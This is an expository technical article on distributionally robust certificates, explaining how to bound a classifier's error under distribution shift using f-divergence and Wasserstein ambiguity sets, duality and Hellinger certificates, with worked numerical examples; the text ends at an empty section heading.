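# Distributionally robust certificates and how much shift they tolerate

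## What a statistical certificate assumes and what an ambiguity set changes

A statistical certificate is a bound on how often a model errs, together with the confidence level and the assumptions under which the bound holds. The usual way to get one is to run the model on labelled cases not used in training, count its mistakes and add a margin for sampling error. The resulting bound applies to the distribution that produced those cases, but the test doesn't show whether it also applies to the cases the model is used on later.

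A distributionally robust certificate bounds the error for every distribution within a stated distance of the distribution that produced the test cases. A sensitivity analysis runs the same calculation in reverse to find the distance at which the bound fails.

### An ordinary certificate

Suppose a classifier made 200 errors on 10,000 held-out cases, a rate of 2%, and its owner may deploy it only if it errs on at most 5% of the cases it meets in use. Let $P$ be the sampling distribution, which produced the held-out cases, and $Q$ the deployment distribution, which will produce the cases in use. The loss $\ell$ is 1 if the classifier gets a case wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so the expected loss $E_P[\ell]$ is the classifier's true error rate on cases from $P$. The observed 2% is only an estimate of that rate.

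Hoeffding's inequality turns the estimate into a bound. For $n$ independent losses between 0 and 1, the chance that the true mean exceeds the observed mean by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $t$ gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2.996}{20{,}000}}\approx 0.0122 .$$

So with 95% confidence, the error rate under $P$ is at most about 3.2%. An exact binomial calculation would give a tighter bound of about 2.25%, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the fact that errors are rare. However, Hoeffding's inequality works for any bounded loss. Both bounds are well below the 5% requirement.

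The calculation bounds $E_P[\ell]$, so it directly settles only a requirement about $P$. It assumes that the test cases are independent draws from $P$ and that the developers settled on the classifier before looking at those cases. Neither assumption concerns deployment, so bounding the expected loss there, $E_Q[\ell]$, requires a further premise, normally that $Q=P$. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) note at the start of *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a held-out estimate stops being valid once the distribution shifts.

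*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) puts the same premise in a more practical form. It defines the evaluation–deployment gap as deployment performance minus benchmark performance and splits it into one term for each assumption that connects the two settings. When all the assumptions hold, the gap is close to zero. The size of each term depends on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions, so the split is a heuristic for deciding which to check first.

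### Three mismatches, one of which more data cures

A test sample can mislead in several ways, which need different remedies. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by when the problem arises.

The first source of error is sampling. A finite sample differs from the distribution that produced it, and a model fitted to the sample may learn patterns that exist only there. For the classifier, sampling error is the gap between the observed 2% and the true rate under $P$, which the 1.2-point margin is meant to cover. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a million test cases would cut it to 0.12 points.

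Shift can also occur after the model is fixed. In this case the sample is representative of $P$, but deployment follows a different distribution $Q$. A million cases from $P$ would tighten the certificate to about 2.1% but would not change the distance between $P$ and $Q$.

Contamination is the reverse case, in which deployment follows the distribution of interest but something corrupted the sample before anyone used it. Suppose 1% of the test records are junk, with arbitrary labels. The observed 2% error rate is then 0.99 times the clean error rate plus 0.01 times the error rate on junk, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The clean rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.0% to 2.0%, and even infinitely many records with the same share of junk would not narrow that range. In the general theory that Blanchet and colleagues review, the best achievable error under contamination is the larger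 of two terms, one that falls as the sample grows and one that depends on the contaminated fraction but not on the sample size.

More data of the same kind reduces sampling error but doesn't fix contamination or a later shift, though a different kind of data, such as labelled cases from deployment, may help with those. Classical robust statistics tries to undo contamination after it has happened, whereas a statistician who faces a later shift has to commit before it happens and so plans for a bad outcome. Blanchet and colleagues present these approaches as two fundamentally different philosophies, though they overlap in places. The working paper *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* shows that, when the data are corrupted, a set built from two of the distances defined below is the smallest that contains the unknown distribution with a given confidence.

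### What data from P cannot settle

A case consists of an input, such as a scan, and an outcome, such as the correct diagnosis. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of outcomes given inputs. Conditional shift changes the distribution of outcomes given inputs.

Suppose the 10,000 test cases include 9,000 easy ones with 90 errors (1%) and 1,000 hard ones with 110 errors (11%). If deployment brings more hard cases but each kind behaves as before, the overall error rate is 1% plus 10 percentage points times the share of hard cases. It reaches the 5% limit when 40% of cases are hard. This is covariate shift, assuming the mix within each kind also stays the same, and the owner could watch for it by counting hard cases, without new labels. Now suppose the share of hard cases stays at 10%, but a new strain of the disease changes which diagnosis is right for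 a given scan. The inputs look the same as before, but the error rate could be anything.

Garg and colleagues show that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in deployment is unidentifiable unless some assumption about the shift determines the distribution of labels given inputs. This holds even if the analyst has perfect knowledge of the deployment inputs and of the source distribution, inputs and labels together. In their example, the inputs come from two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, and the proportions of the mixture change. The change could be explained by covariate shift or by label shift, in which the classes change in frequency but each class keeps its own distribution of inputs. Both explanations fit the same labelled source data and unlabelled deployment data, but they imply different error rates, so no method can be right under both.

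The premise $Q=P$ is untestable only when there are no deployment data of any kind, because data from $P$ alone carry no information about $Q$. Labelled cases from $Q$ would test the premise directly, and unlabelled cases would test whether the input distribution is the same under $Q$ as under $P$.

The narrow sense still limits any approval procedure that looks only at data from $P$. Bi, Pinilla and Zhu (2026), in *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens*, derive this limit for laboratories deciding whether a learned rule may replace a fixed measurement plan, and the argument also applies to the classifier. Suppose the designer promises that, whatever $Q$ is, the procedure will approve a classifier at most one time in twenty if its deployment error exceeds 5%. Consider two possible deployments, one with 2% error and one with 50%. The test data have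 the same distribution in both, so the procedure approves the classifier equally often. The promise caps the approval rate at one in twenty for the bad deployment, and therefore for the good one too. Approving at random one time in twenty, without looking at the data, would keep the same promise and approve the classifier at least as often in the good deployment.

Unlabelled deployment inputs do not help the procedure if the two deployments share the same inputs. Bi and colleagues note that labelled data from the target setting does help, with one portion held back for the final evaluation. This data only makes the rule testable, and the rule may still fail.

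The alternative is to assume a link between the two settings. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Test*, do this for physical systems such as power grids, where operators can observe the new operating conditions but not yet the failures that follow from them. They train an encoder on past data and assume that the encoded conditions of stable runs keep the same distribution when the setting changes, and that those of unstable runs do too. The encoded conditions in deployment then follow a mixture of these two known distributions, and the mixing weight is the failure rate, so under this assumption unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. If the two distributions drift by a total amount $\delta$, the test's estimate of the failure rate is off by at most $\delta$ divided by the distance between the distributions. In an experiment with deliberately injected drift, the test still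 decided correctly with high probability as long as the drift stayed below the margin of safety.

### A set in place of the premise

A distributionally robust certificate makes the same sort of move directly on $P$ and $Q$. Instead of assuming $Q=P$, the analyst names an ambiguity set, the set of distributions over which the certificate must hold. Usually this is a ball around $P$:

$$\mathcal U_\rho(P)=\{Q : d(Q,P)\le \rho\}.$$

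Here $d$ is some measure of distance between distributions, and the radius $\rho$ fixes how far from $P$ a distribution may lie and still belong. The worst-case risk is the largest expected loss over the set,

$$R(\rho)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U_\rho(P)}E_Q[\ell].$$

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, write the resulting certificate as an implication: for all $Q$, if $d(Q,P)\le\rho$, then $E_Q[\ell]\le C(\rho,P)$, where $C$ is computable. Any computable upper bound on $R(\rho)$ will serve as $C$.

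When the radius $\rho$ is 0, the set contains only $P$, and the certificate is the ordinary one, about 3.2% including the margin for sampling error. At the other extreme, the set contains every distribution on the possible cases, including one that produces only cases the classifier gets wrong, so the worst-case risk is 100%. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the method as lying between the extremes of knowing the distribution completely and knowing only the range of possible values.

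The 95% in such a certificate still refers only to the randomness of drawing the sample from $P$. It is not the probability that $Q$ lies within the ball, and the certificate gives no such probability. Data from $P$ cannot check that claim because it is about $Q$. Whether the ambiguity set weakens the untestable assumption or only replaces it with another depends on what can justify the radius.

### Measures of distance

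A radius means nothing until one says what it measures. Most of the common choices are f-divergences, which start from the likelihood ratio $dQ/dP$: how many times more probable a case is under $Q$ than under $P$. Given a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the divergence is

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=E_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right].$$

If $Q=P$ the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero.

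In this example, each case has only two outcomes, error and correct. Errors have probability 2% under $P$ and 5% under $Q$, the most the owner will accept. The likelihood ratio is $0.05/0.02=2.5$ on errors and $0.95/0.98\approx0.969$ on correct cases. The chi-square divergence uses $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, so it equals $0.02\times1.5^2+0.98\times(-0.0306)^2\approx0.0459$. The table gives the other measures for this pair and for a second pair in which the classifier never errs under $P$.

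| Measure | $f(t)$ | Errors 2% under P, 5% under Q | Errors 0% under P, 5% under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (Kullback–Leibler) | $t\ln t-t+1$ | 0.0163 | infinite |
| Chi-square | $(t-1)^2$ | 0.0459 | infinite |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Squared Hellinger | $\tfrac12(\sqrt t-1)^2$ | 0.0035 | 0.0253 |
| Wasserstein, outcomes one unit apart | none | 0.03 | 0.05 |

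Total variation is the easiest to interpret, as the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one event. The KL and chi-square divergences are infinite for every distribution that gives positive probability to something impossible under $P$. A KL or chi-square ball of any finite radius therefore leaves out all such distributions, and a certificate based on one does not cover kinds of case that cannot occur under $P$. Total variation and Hellinger balls can include these distributions, because the fuller definition of f-divergence in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) assigns such probability a penalty that is finite for these two measures.

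Conventions vary enough to cause mistakes. Some authors halve the chi-square divergence. Weber and colleagues keep the factor of one half in the Hellinger distance, as the table does, but state their radius as the distance, not its square. For the first pair, that distance would be 0.059. KL and chi-square also change when $P$ and $Q$ are swapped. For the first pair, KL drops from 0.0163 to 0.0121. The two-outcome figures are lower limits for the f-divergences, because grouping cases into "errors" and "correct" cannot increase an f-divergence. The full distributions of inputs and labels may therefore be much further apart than their error rates suggest.

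The Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability has to move. Kuhn and colleagues explain it with two piles of sand. The effort of moving a unit of sand is measured here by the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the least total effort needed to reshape one pile into the other. In the first pair, 3% of the probability has to move from "correct" to "error". The Wasserstein distance is 0.03 if those points are one unit apart and 0.3 if they are ten units apart, while any given f-divergence is the same in both cases.

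Suppose a thermometer always reads 20.0 degrees under $P$ and 20.1 under $Q$. The Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$ is 0.1. Total variation is 1, its maximum, and KL is infinite, because the two distributions have no reading in common. An f-divergence ball lets the mix of existing cases change, so a hospital that expects older patients has reason to consider one. If the hospital instead expects a slightly miscalibrated scanner, it has reason to consider a Wasserstein ball, which lets the cases themselves change a little.

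### From Scarf's newsvendor to a fixed classifier

In 1958 Herbert Scarf asked how many copies a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. He chose the order that maximised expected profit under the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra call this arguably the first distributionally robust model. For decades afterwards, ambiguity sets were mostly defined by such constraints on moments. Kuhn and colleagues explain that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets retain implausible distributions that ample data could have ruled out.

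Delage and Ye gave the field its present name, distributionally robust optimization, in 2010. Peter Huber had earlier used the word "distributional" in robust statistics for methods that withstand outliers. Ben-Tal and colleagues in 2013, and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, replaced moment constraints with neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, whose radius can shrink as data accumulate. From about 2018, several groups used optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, to extend the neighbourhoods to continuous quantities.

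Most of this work is about choosing a decision. In machine learning the decision is the model's parameters $\theta$, and the problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal U_\rho}E_Q[\ell_\theta].$$

A certificate needs only the inner part, with $\theta$ already fixed, which Kuhn and colleagues call "nature's subproblem". A certificate can therefore be useful even when robust training is not. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) reports a result of Hu and colleagues that robust training gains nothing over ordinary training if one measures classification error and assumes only that $Q$ is close to $P$ in some f-divergence. With a loss of 0 or 1, the least favourable distribution can only give errors more weight, so the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error rate and the radius. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest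 worst-case error.

This is convenient for certification, where the goal is to bound a classifier's error rate rather than reduce it. For f-divergences, the highest error rate that the classifier with 200 errors could reach at a given radius follows from the 2% and the radius, plus an allowance for sampling error. Weber and colleagues' Hellinger bound for a bounded loss similarly uses only the mean and variance of the loss under $P$. They estimate both from a finite sample (with Hoeffding's inequality for the mean) and need no access to the model's internals. That let them certify image classifiers at the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, whereas the earlier Wasserstein certificates they compare with needed smoothness conditions that are hard to verify for large networks.

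## Worst-case error over an f-divergence ball

Computing a classifier's worst-case error over an f-divergence ball takes a few lines of arithmetic if its error rate is known. The general method works for any loss and is easiest to understand as a game against an adversary who can change how often each case occurs, as long as the resulting distribution stays inside the ball.

### Reweighting on a budget

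Leave sampling error aside for the moment and treat the observed 2% as the true error rate under $P$. Each of the $n=10{,}000$ held-out cases then has weight $1/n$. The adversary replaces these weights with new ones, $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n$, which must be non-negative and sum to 1. The likelihood ratio of case $i$ is $n\omega_i$, so Blanchet and colleagues write the budget as

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(n\omega_i)\le\rho .$$

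Within that limit the adversary makes the weighted loss $\sum_i\omega_i\ell_i$ as large as possible.

Suppose the error rate is 2%, the divergence is chi-square, and the radius is 0.01. Because $f$ is convex, spreading a given total weight unevenly among the errors increases the divergence without raising the error rate. The adversary therefore needs only two ratios, $a$ for errors and $b$ for correct cases. The weights sum to 1 if $0.02a+0.98b=1$, and the shift uses the full radius if $0.02(a-1)^2+0.98(b-1)^2=0.01$. The solution with $a>1$ is $a=1.7$ and $b\approx0.986$, which raises the error rate from 2% to $1.7\times2\%=3.4\%$.

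Other losses take more than two values, such as the cost of each mistake in money. Under a chi-square budget, the adversary raises the weight of a case in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the mean, and lowers it in the same way for losses below the mean. The result is

$$R(\rho)=E_P[\ell]+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)} ,$$

provided this rule makes no weight negative. If it does, the right-hand side is still a valid upper bound, as follows from a formula in Kuhn and colleagues that expresses the chi-square divergence through means and variances. The variance matters because reweighting only helps the adversary if losses differ between cases. A loss of exactly 0.02 on every case has the same mean as the classifier's loss, but no reweighting can change it.

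For other smooth choices of $f$, Blanchet and colleagues approximate the worst case at small radii by $E_P[\ell]+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)/f''(1)}$. This is not a certificate, because it can be lower than the true worst case. At a KL radius of 0.01, it gives 3.98% for the classifier, while the exact worst case is 4.3%.

### From a search over distributions to two numbers

Searching over ten thousand weights is manageable, but $P$ may spread its probability over infinitely many cases. Duality replaces the search over distributions with a search over two multipliers, $\lambda_0$ for the constraint that total probability is one and $\lambda\ge0$ for the bound on divergence.

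Write $t=dQ/dP$ for the likelihood ratio. For any prices and any $Q$ in a KL or chi-square ball,

$$E_Q[\ell]\le\lambda_0+\lambda\rho+E_P\big[(\ell-\lambda_0)\,t-\lambda f(t)\big].$$

The $\lambda_0$ terms cancel because $t$ has mean 1 under $P$. The right side is then $E_Q[\ell]$ plus $\lambda$ times the slack in the divergence constraint, and this second term can't be negative.

No constraint now ties one case to another, so one can maximise the expression in brackets separately for each case. Its maximum over $t\ge0$ is $\lambda f^*\big((\ell-\lambda_0)/\lambda\big)$, where $f^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{st-f(t)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. The last step is to pick the prices that give the lowest bound:

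$$R(\rho)=\inf_{\lambda_0,\ \lambda\ge0}\ \lambda_0+\lambda\rho+E_P\!\left[\lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell-\lambda_0}{\lambda}\right)\right].$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove that the dual problem gives exactly the worst-case expected loss if the radius is positive, $f$ is continuous at 1 and the expected loss under $P$ is not minus infinity. For total variation and Hellinger balls, the dual variables must also satisfy a condition involving the largest loss on any possible case, including cases that never occur under $P$.

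For the chi-square divergence, $f^*(s)=(s/2+1)^2-1$ when $s\ge-2$. In the running example the best multipliers are $\lambda_0=0.02$ and $\lambda=0.7$, which give 3.4% again. A poor guess still gives a valid bound. For example, $\lambda=1$ with the same $\lambda_0$ gives 3.49%. Anyone can therefore check a certificate by substituting the two multipliers, without trusting the software that found them. The optimal $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst case grows with the radius, so increasing the radius from 0.010 to 0.011 adds about 0.07 percentage points.

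With KL, one can solve for $\lambda_0$ by hand, which leaves a search over a single number:

$$R(\rho)=\inf_{\lambda>0}\ \lambda\rho+\lambda\ln E_P\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right].$$

### A cap on the likelihood ratio

Instead of an overall budget, the analyst can set a cap, so that no case becomes more than $1/\beta$ times as probable as it was under $P$. This amounts to setting $f$ to zero for ratios up to $1/\beta$ and to infinity above it. The conjugate is then $f^*(s)=\max\{s,0\}/\beta$, the price $\lambda$ drops out, and the dual becomes

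$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\ell)=\inf_{\tau}\ \tau+\frac1\beta E_P\big[\max\{\ell-\tau,0\}\big].$$

This is the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance. When losses vary continuously, it is the average of the worst $\beta$ share of them. The adversary raises the weight of the worst cases to the cap until they account for all the probability, and gives the rest no weight.

For a classifier with error rate $p$, the worst-case error is $p/\beta$, capped at 100%. In the running example, this is 4% with $\beta=0.5$ and 20% with $\beta=0.1$. Any group that makes up at least a tenth of $P$ has a likelihood ratio of at most 10, so its error rate can't exceed 20%, even if no one has thought to define the group. The hard cases from the earlier example were a tenth of the data and had an error rate of 11%, which is within this bound. Blanchet and colleagues cite work by Duchi and Namkoong that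 uses f-divergence sets to guard against poor performance in minority subpopulations.

In a total variation ball of radius $\rho$, the adversary removes the $\rho$ share of cases with the lowest losses and moves that probability to the highest available loss. The remaining cases contribute $(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(\ell)$ to the worst-case expected loss, and the moved probability contributes $\rho$ times the highest loss. For the classifier at a radius of 0.01, these terms are 2% and 1%, so the worst-case error is 3%.

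### Why only the error rate matters for 0-1 loss

The chi-square example used only the classifier's 2% error rate. For any f-divergence, that rate is enough to compute the worst-case error over the ball, even though the ball contains joint distributions of inputs and labels.

Let $p$ be the error rate under $P$ and $q$ the error rate under some $Q$. The likelihood ratio averages $q/p$ over the errors and $(1-q)/(1-p)$ over the correct cases. Since $f$ is convex, replacing the ratio by its average within each group can only reduce the divergence:

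$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\ \ge\ p\,f\!\left(\frac qp\right)+(1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the divergence between two biased coins, one that lands on "error" with probability $q$ and one with probability $p$. For every $Q$ in the ball, this divergence is at most $\rho$. Any $q$ that satisfies this bound is attainable, because multiplying the probability of every error by $q/p$ and of every correct case by $(1-q)/(1-p)$ gives a $Q$ for which the two sides are equal. The worst-case error is therefore the largest $q$ whose coin divergence from $p$ is at most $\rho$.

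The table applies this to the running example. The last column replaces 2% with 2.25%, the exact binomial upper limit, so those figures hold with 95% confidence over the draw of the test cases. The substitution is valid because the worst-case error increases with $p$.

| Measure | Radius | Weight on each error | Worst-case error, $p=2\%$ | Worst-case error, $p=2.25\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1.5 | 3.0% | 3.25% |
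| Chi-square | 0.01 | 1.7 | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| KL | 0.01 | 2.1 | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.01 (distance 0.1) | 3.9 | 7.8% | 8.3% |

The same number, 0.01, is compatible with the 5% requirement under three measures and violates it under the fourth.

The reduction makes the certificate easy to compute, but it also means that the certificate depends only on the classifier's error rate. Suppose one classifier makes all its errors on night-time images and another makes the same number at random. They get identical certificates, although a shift to night-time images would raise only the first classifier's error rate.

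It can also be far too pessimistic when the analyst knows something about the shift. If label noise makes the chance of error 2% at every input, covariate shift can't change the error rate. The joint ball still allows an error rate of 3.4% at a chi-square radius of 0.01, because it includes conditional shifts too. If the input completely determines the label, however, reweighting inputs is enough to reweight errors, so considering only covariate shifts doesn't tighten the bound.

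*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) proposes training a model so that a statistical detector finds no shift in its data. Part of its theory uses the coin divergence to analyze a detector that takes the model's losses as input. If this detector can't distinguish training from test data, the KL divergence between the coins for the expected training and test losses must be small, so the expected losses must be close. The detector is of little use in training, though, because a model can avoid detection by overfitting until every training loss is zero.

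### A certificate from the mean and variance

In 2022 Weber and colleagues used a different method to derive their Hellinger certificate for bounded losses, adapting an idea from quantum chemistry, where similar inequalities bound the expected values of physical quantities.

The method treats the square root of a probability density as a vector. This vector has length 1 because the density integrates to 1, and the inner product of the vectors for $P$ and $Q$ is $1-H^2$, where $H$ is the Hellinger distance. The loss $\ell$ is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $g=1-\ell$. The proof uses the Gram matrix of inner products between three vectors, $\sqrt Q$, $\sqrt P$ and $g\sqrt P$. The distance $H$ and the mean and variance of the loss under $P$ fix every entry except the inner product of $\sqrt Q$ with $g\sqrt P$. The determinant of a Gram matrix is never negative, which gives a quadratic inequality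 that confines this unknown entry to an interval. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then converts the lower end of the interval into a lower bound on $E_Q[g]$, which is equivalent to an upper bound on the expected loss under $Q$.

With mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and Hellinger radius $\rho$ (here the distance, not its square), the result is

$$E_Q[\ell]\le\mu+2C_\rho\,\sigma+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)\left[1-\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}\right],\qquad C_\rho=(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)} .$$

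For 0-1 loss this agrees exactly with the coin calculation, and the geometry shows why. An error rate of 2% corresponds to an angle of 8.13 degrees, whose squared sine is 0.02. A Hellinger distance of 0.1 lets the adversary rotate the vector by a further 8.11 degrees. The squared sine of the total angle is 0.078, so the worst-case error rate is 7.8%. The formula applies as long as $\rho^2\le1-\sqrt p$. At that limit the total angle reaches 90 degrees and the worst-case error rate is 100%.

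Centring the ball on a finite sample of observed cases fails for continuous data, because every continuous distribution is at the maximum Hellinger distance of 1 from any finite set of points, so the ball would exclude $P$ itself. Weber and colleagues keep the ball centred on $P$ and use the sample only to bound the mean and standard deviation. They use Hoeffding's inequality for the mean and Maurer and Pontil's for the standard deviation, and split the permitted failure probability between the two. Their experiments use 99% confidence.

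Following this recipe for 200 errors in 10,000 cases gives a certificate of about 10.3% at Hellinger distance 0.1. Most of the increase over 7.8% is avoidable for 0-1 loss, because the error rate determines the variance. One exact binomial limit can therefore replace both inequalities, which lowers the certificate to about 8.5% at the same confidence. Weber and colleagues point out that sharper inequalities might help when the variance is low.

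### Label shifts and coloured digits

Weber and colleagues computed certificates for image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller ten-class dataset, and for language models on Yelp reviews and SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The models included EfficientNet-B7 for ImageNet and BERT for Yelp. They certified classification error and a smoother bounded loss on all four datasets. On two-class versions of the image datasets, they also certified AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. These were the first useful certificates of this kind at ImageNet scale. The models are now old, but the method applies unchanged to newer ones.

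The bounds were compared with actual losses under 100,000 random label shifts on CIFAR-10 and Yelp, generated by thinning out classes, removing them or adding unseen ones. For label shifts, the Hellinger distance can be computed from the class frequencies alone. The certificates held, as the theorem implies they should when the distance is known, but there was a clear gap between the certified and actual losses.

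They say this is because random shifts are unlikely to be the worst case and because the Hellinger ball contains many distributions that are not label shifts.

The second effect can be very large. Suppose the running classifier handles ten equally common classes and one of them disappears. The Hellinger distance is about 0.23, and at that distance the certificate guarantees only that the error rate is at most 20%. But no case has become more than 10/9 times as probable, so the error rate can't exceed 2.2%. An analyst who knew in advance that at most one class might vanish could use this cap on the likelihood ratio to certify 2.2%.

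A second experiment, on a coloured version of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, shows the opposite. The digits 0 to 4 are green in training and 5 to 9 are red, and the test set swaps the colours. A classifier trained to separate the two groups learns to rely on colour, so it is perfect in training and fails after the swap. Weber and colleagues mixed the two distributions, with a share $\gamma$ from training and $1-\gamma$ from the swapped set. Because the two have no images in common, the squared Hellinger distance from the training distribution to the mixture is $1-\sqrt\gamma$.

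The certificates were close to the actual losses here because the shift moved probability onto errors, as the worst-case shift would. With no errors under $P$, the bound reduces to $\rho^2(2-\rho^2)$, which equals $1-\gamma$ at this distance. The true error rate is also $1-\gamma$ if the classifier gets every swapped image wrong. The looseness of a certificate therefore depends on the shift as well as the bound, and good agreement on coloured digits is no reason to expect it elsewhere.

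### New cases, many dimensions and unknown distances

No KL or chi-square certificate could have covered the coloured-digit mixtures, because the swapped images never occur in training. For the same reason, these certificates can't cover ordinary changes such as a hospital scanning one patient in a thousand on a new machine whose images never occur under $P$. The total variation distance for that change is at most 0.001, so a total variation certificate still guarantees an error rate of at most 2.1%.

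Certificates based on total variation or Hellinger distance also become loose when many features shift slightly at once. Suppose the inputs consist of $d$ independent, normally distributed features, and each one moves by a tenth of its standard deviation. The squared Hellinger distance is then $1-e^{-0.01d/8}$. With 100 features, the certified worst-case error for the running classifier is about 35%. With 1,600, the number of pixels in a 40-by-40 image, it is 100%. The shift may barely affect the classifier, but an f-divergence measures only how easily the two distributions can be told apart, and small differences across many features make that easy.

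The owner also needs to judge whether deployment lies inside the ball, which is much harder than computing the certificate. Two finite samples of photographs will usually have no image in common, even if they come from the same distribution, so their empirical distributions are as far apart as possible. An estimator therefore has to assume something about the likelihood ratio, such as smoothness, or else group the cases. Since grouping can't increase an f-divergence, the grouped data can show that $Q$ is outside the ball but not that it is inside. Grouping cases by whether the model got them right would isolate the part of the shift that changes the error rate, but this requires labels from deployment, and with those the owner could measure the error rate directly.

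Weber and colleagues called estimating these divergences largely an open problem. Three years later, *ODD* (2025) cites the same difficulty to explain why theoretical bounds of this general type seldom yield a usable estimate of performance on a new distribution. *ODD*'s own method estimates performance under shift from unlabelled deployment data instead of a chosen radius. In its tests, the bounds mostly stayed within their allowed failure rate but exceeded it at a few settings.

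Another response is to stop treating the model as a black box. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) measures how far the inputs move, so a slight change in every pixel can count as a small shift. But it has to assume covariate shift, and it needs a verified limit on how sharply the model's predictions change with the input.

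## Worst-case error over a Wasserstein ball

In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary moves cases instead of reweighting them, for example by making a scan slightly brighter. The radius limits the average distance moved. A moved case can become an input that never occurs under $P$, which KL and chi-square balls don't allow.

The drawback is that the error rate alone no longer determines the worst-case error, which also depends on how far each case is from becoming an error and on the units used to measure that distance.

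### A price on distance

Let $c(z,z_0)$ be the cost of moving a case from $z_0$ to $z$. Here it is the distance between the two inputs, and changing the label costs infinitely much, so each case keeps its label as it moves. The worst-case risk again has a dual, this time with a single multiplier $\gamma$:

$$R(\rho)=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\ \gamma\rho+E_P[\varphi_\gamma(Z)],\qquad \varphi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_z\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}.$$

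The multiplier $\gamma$ is a penalty per unit of distance. If the adversary moves a case that starts at $z_0$, $\varphi_\gamma(z_0)$ is the largest value it can achieve for the loss at the new point minus the penalty for the distance moved.

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. For any $Q$ in the ball, some plan turns $P$ into $Q$ at an average transport cost of at most $\rho$. By the definition of $\varphi_\gamma$, a case that moves from $z_0$ to $z$ ends with a loss of at most $\varphi_\gamma(z_0)+\gamma c(z,z_0)$. Averaging over all cases gives the bound for any loss and any $\gamma \ge 0$. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that, for continuous losses and transport costs, minimizing the bound over $\gamma$ gives exactly the worst-case expected loss. Equality also holds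 for 0-1 loss if cases exactly on the decision boundary count as errors.

A simpler bound follows if the loss has a Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that moving a case by a distance $d$ changes its loss by at most $Ld$. At a price of $\gamma=L$ no move is worth its cost, so $\varphi_L=\ell$ and

$$R(\rho)\le E_P[\ell]+L\rho .$$

With an expected loss of 0.02, a Lipschitz constant of 3 and a radius of 0.003, the worst-case expected loss is at most 0.02 + 3 × 0.003 = 0.029. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the same bound from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. This theorem equates the Wasserstein distance between two distributions with the largest difference between their expected values of any function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

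The bound doesn't apply directly to the error rate, because 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### The cheapest 3% of cases

The full dual does handle 0-1 loss. The adversary leaves existing errors where they are and pushes correct cases across the decision boundary, starting with the closest, until the average distance moved over all cases reaches the radius. To raise the running classifier's error rate from 2% to 5%, it must push 3% of all cases across. If the closest correct cases making up that 3% lie 0.1 units from the boundary on average, the average distance moved over all cases is $0.03\times0.1=0.003$, so a radius of 0.003 is enough to reach the 5% limit.

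To see how the error grows with the radius, suppose the correct cases near the boundary are evenly spaced, with 1.5% of all cases in each 0.1 units of distance. The correct cases within 0.2 units of the boundary then make up 3% of all cases. The dual is minimized at $\gamma=5$, where the error gained by moving a case exceeds the penalty only if the move is shorter than 0.2 units. The radius term is $5\times0.003=1.5\%$ and the average of $\varphi_5$ is 3.5%, for a total of 5%.

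At radius $\rho$, the worst-case error here is $0.02+\sqrt{0.3\rho}$. A quarter of that radius produces half of the increase in error, because the first cases to cross are those that need to move the least.

These figures hold when the error rate and the distances under $P$ are known. With a finite test set, one can fix $\gamma$ before looking at the cases. The earlier Hoeffding margin of 1.22 points then applies to the average of $\varphi_\gamma$, because $\varphi_\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Allowing for this margin cuts the tolerable radius from 0.003 to about 0.001, with $\gamma$ at about 8.4. The ball is still centred on $P$. If it were centred on the sample, its radius would also have to allow for the sample's distance from $P$, which Kuhn and colleagues show can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/m}$ for inputs with $m$ dimensions.

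### Margins and units

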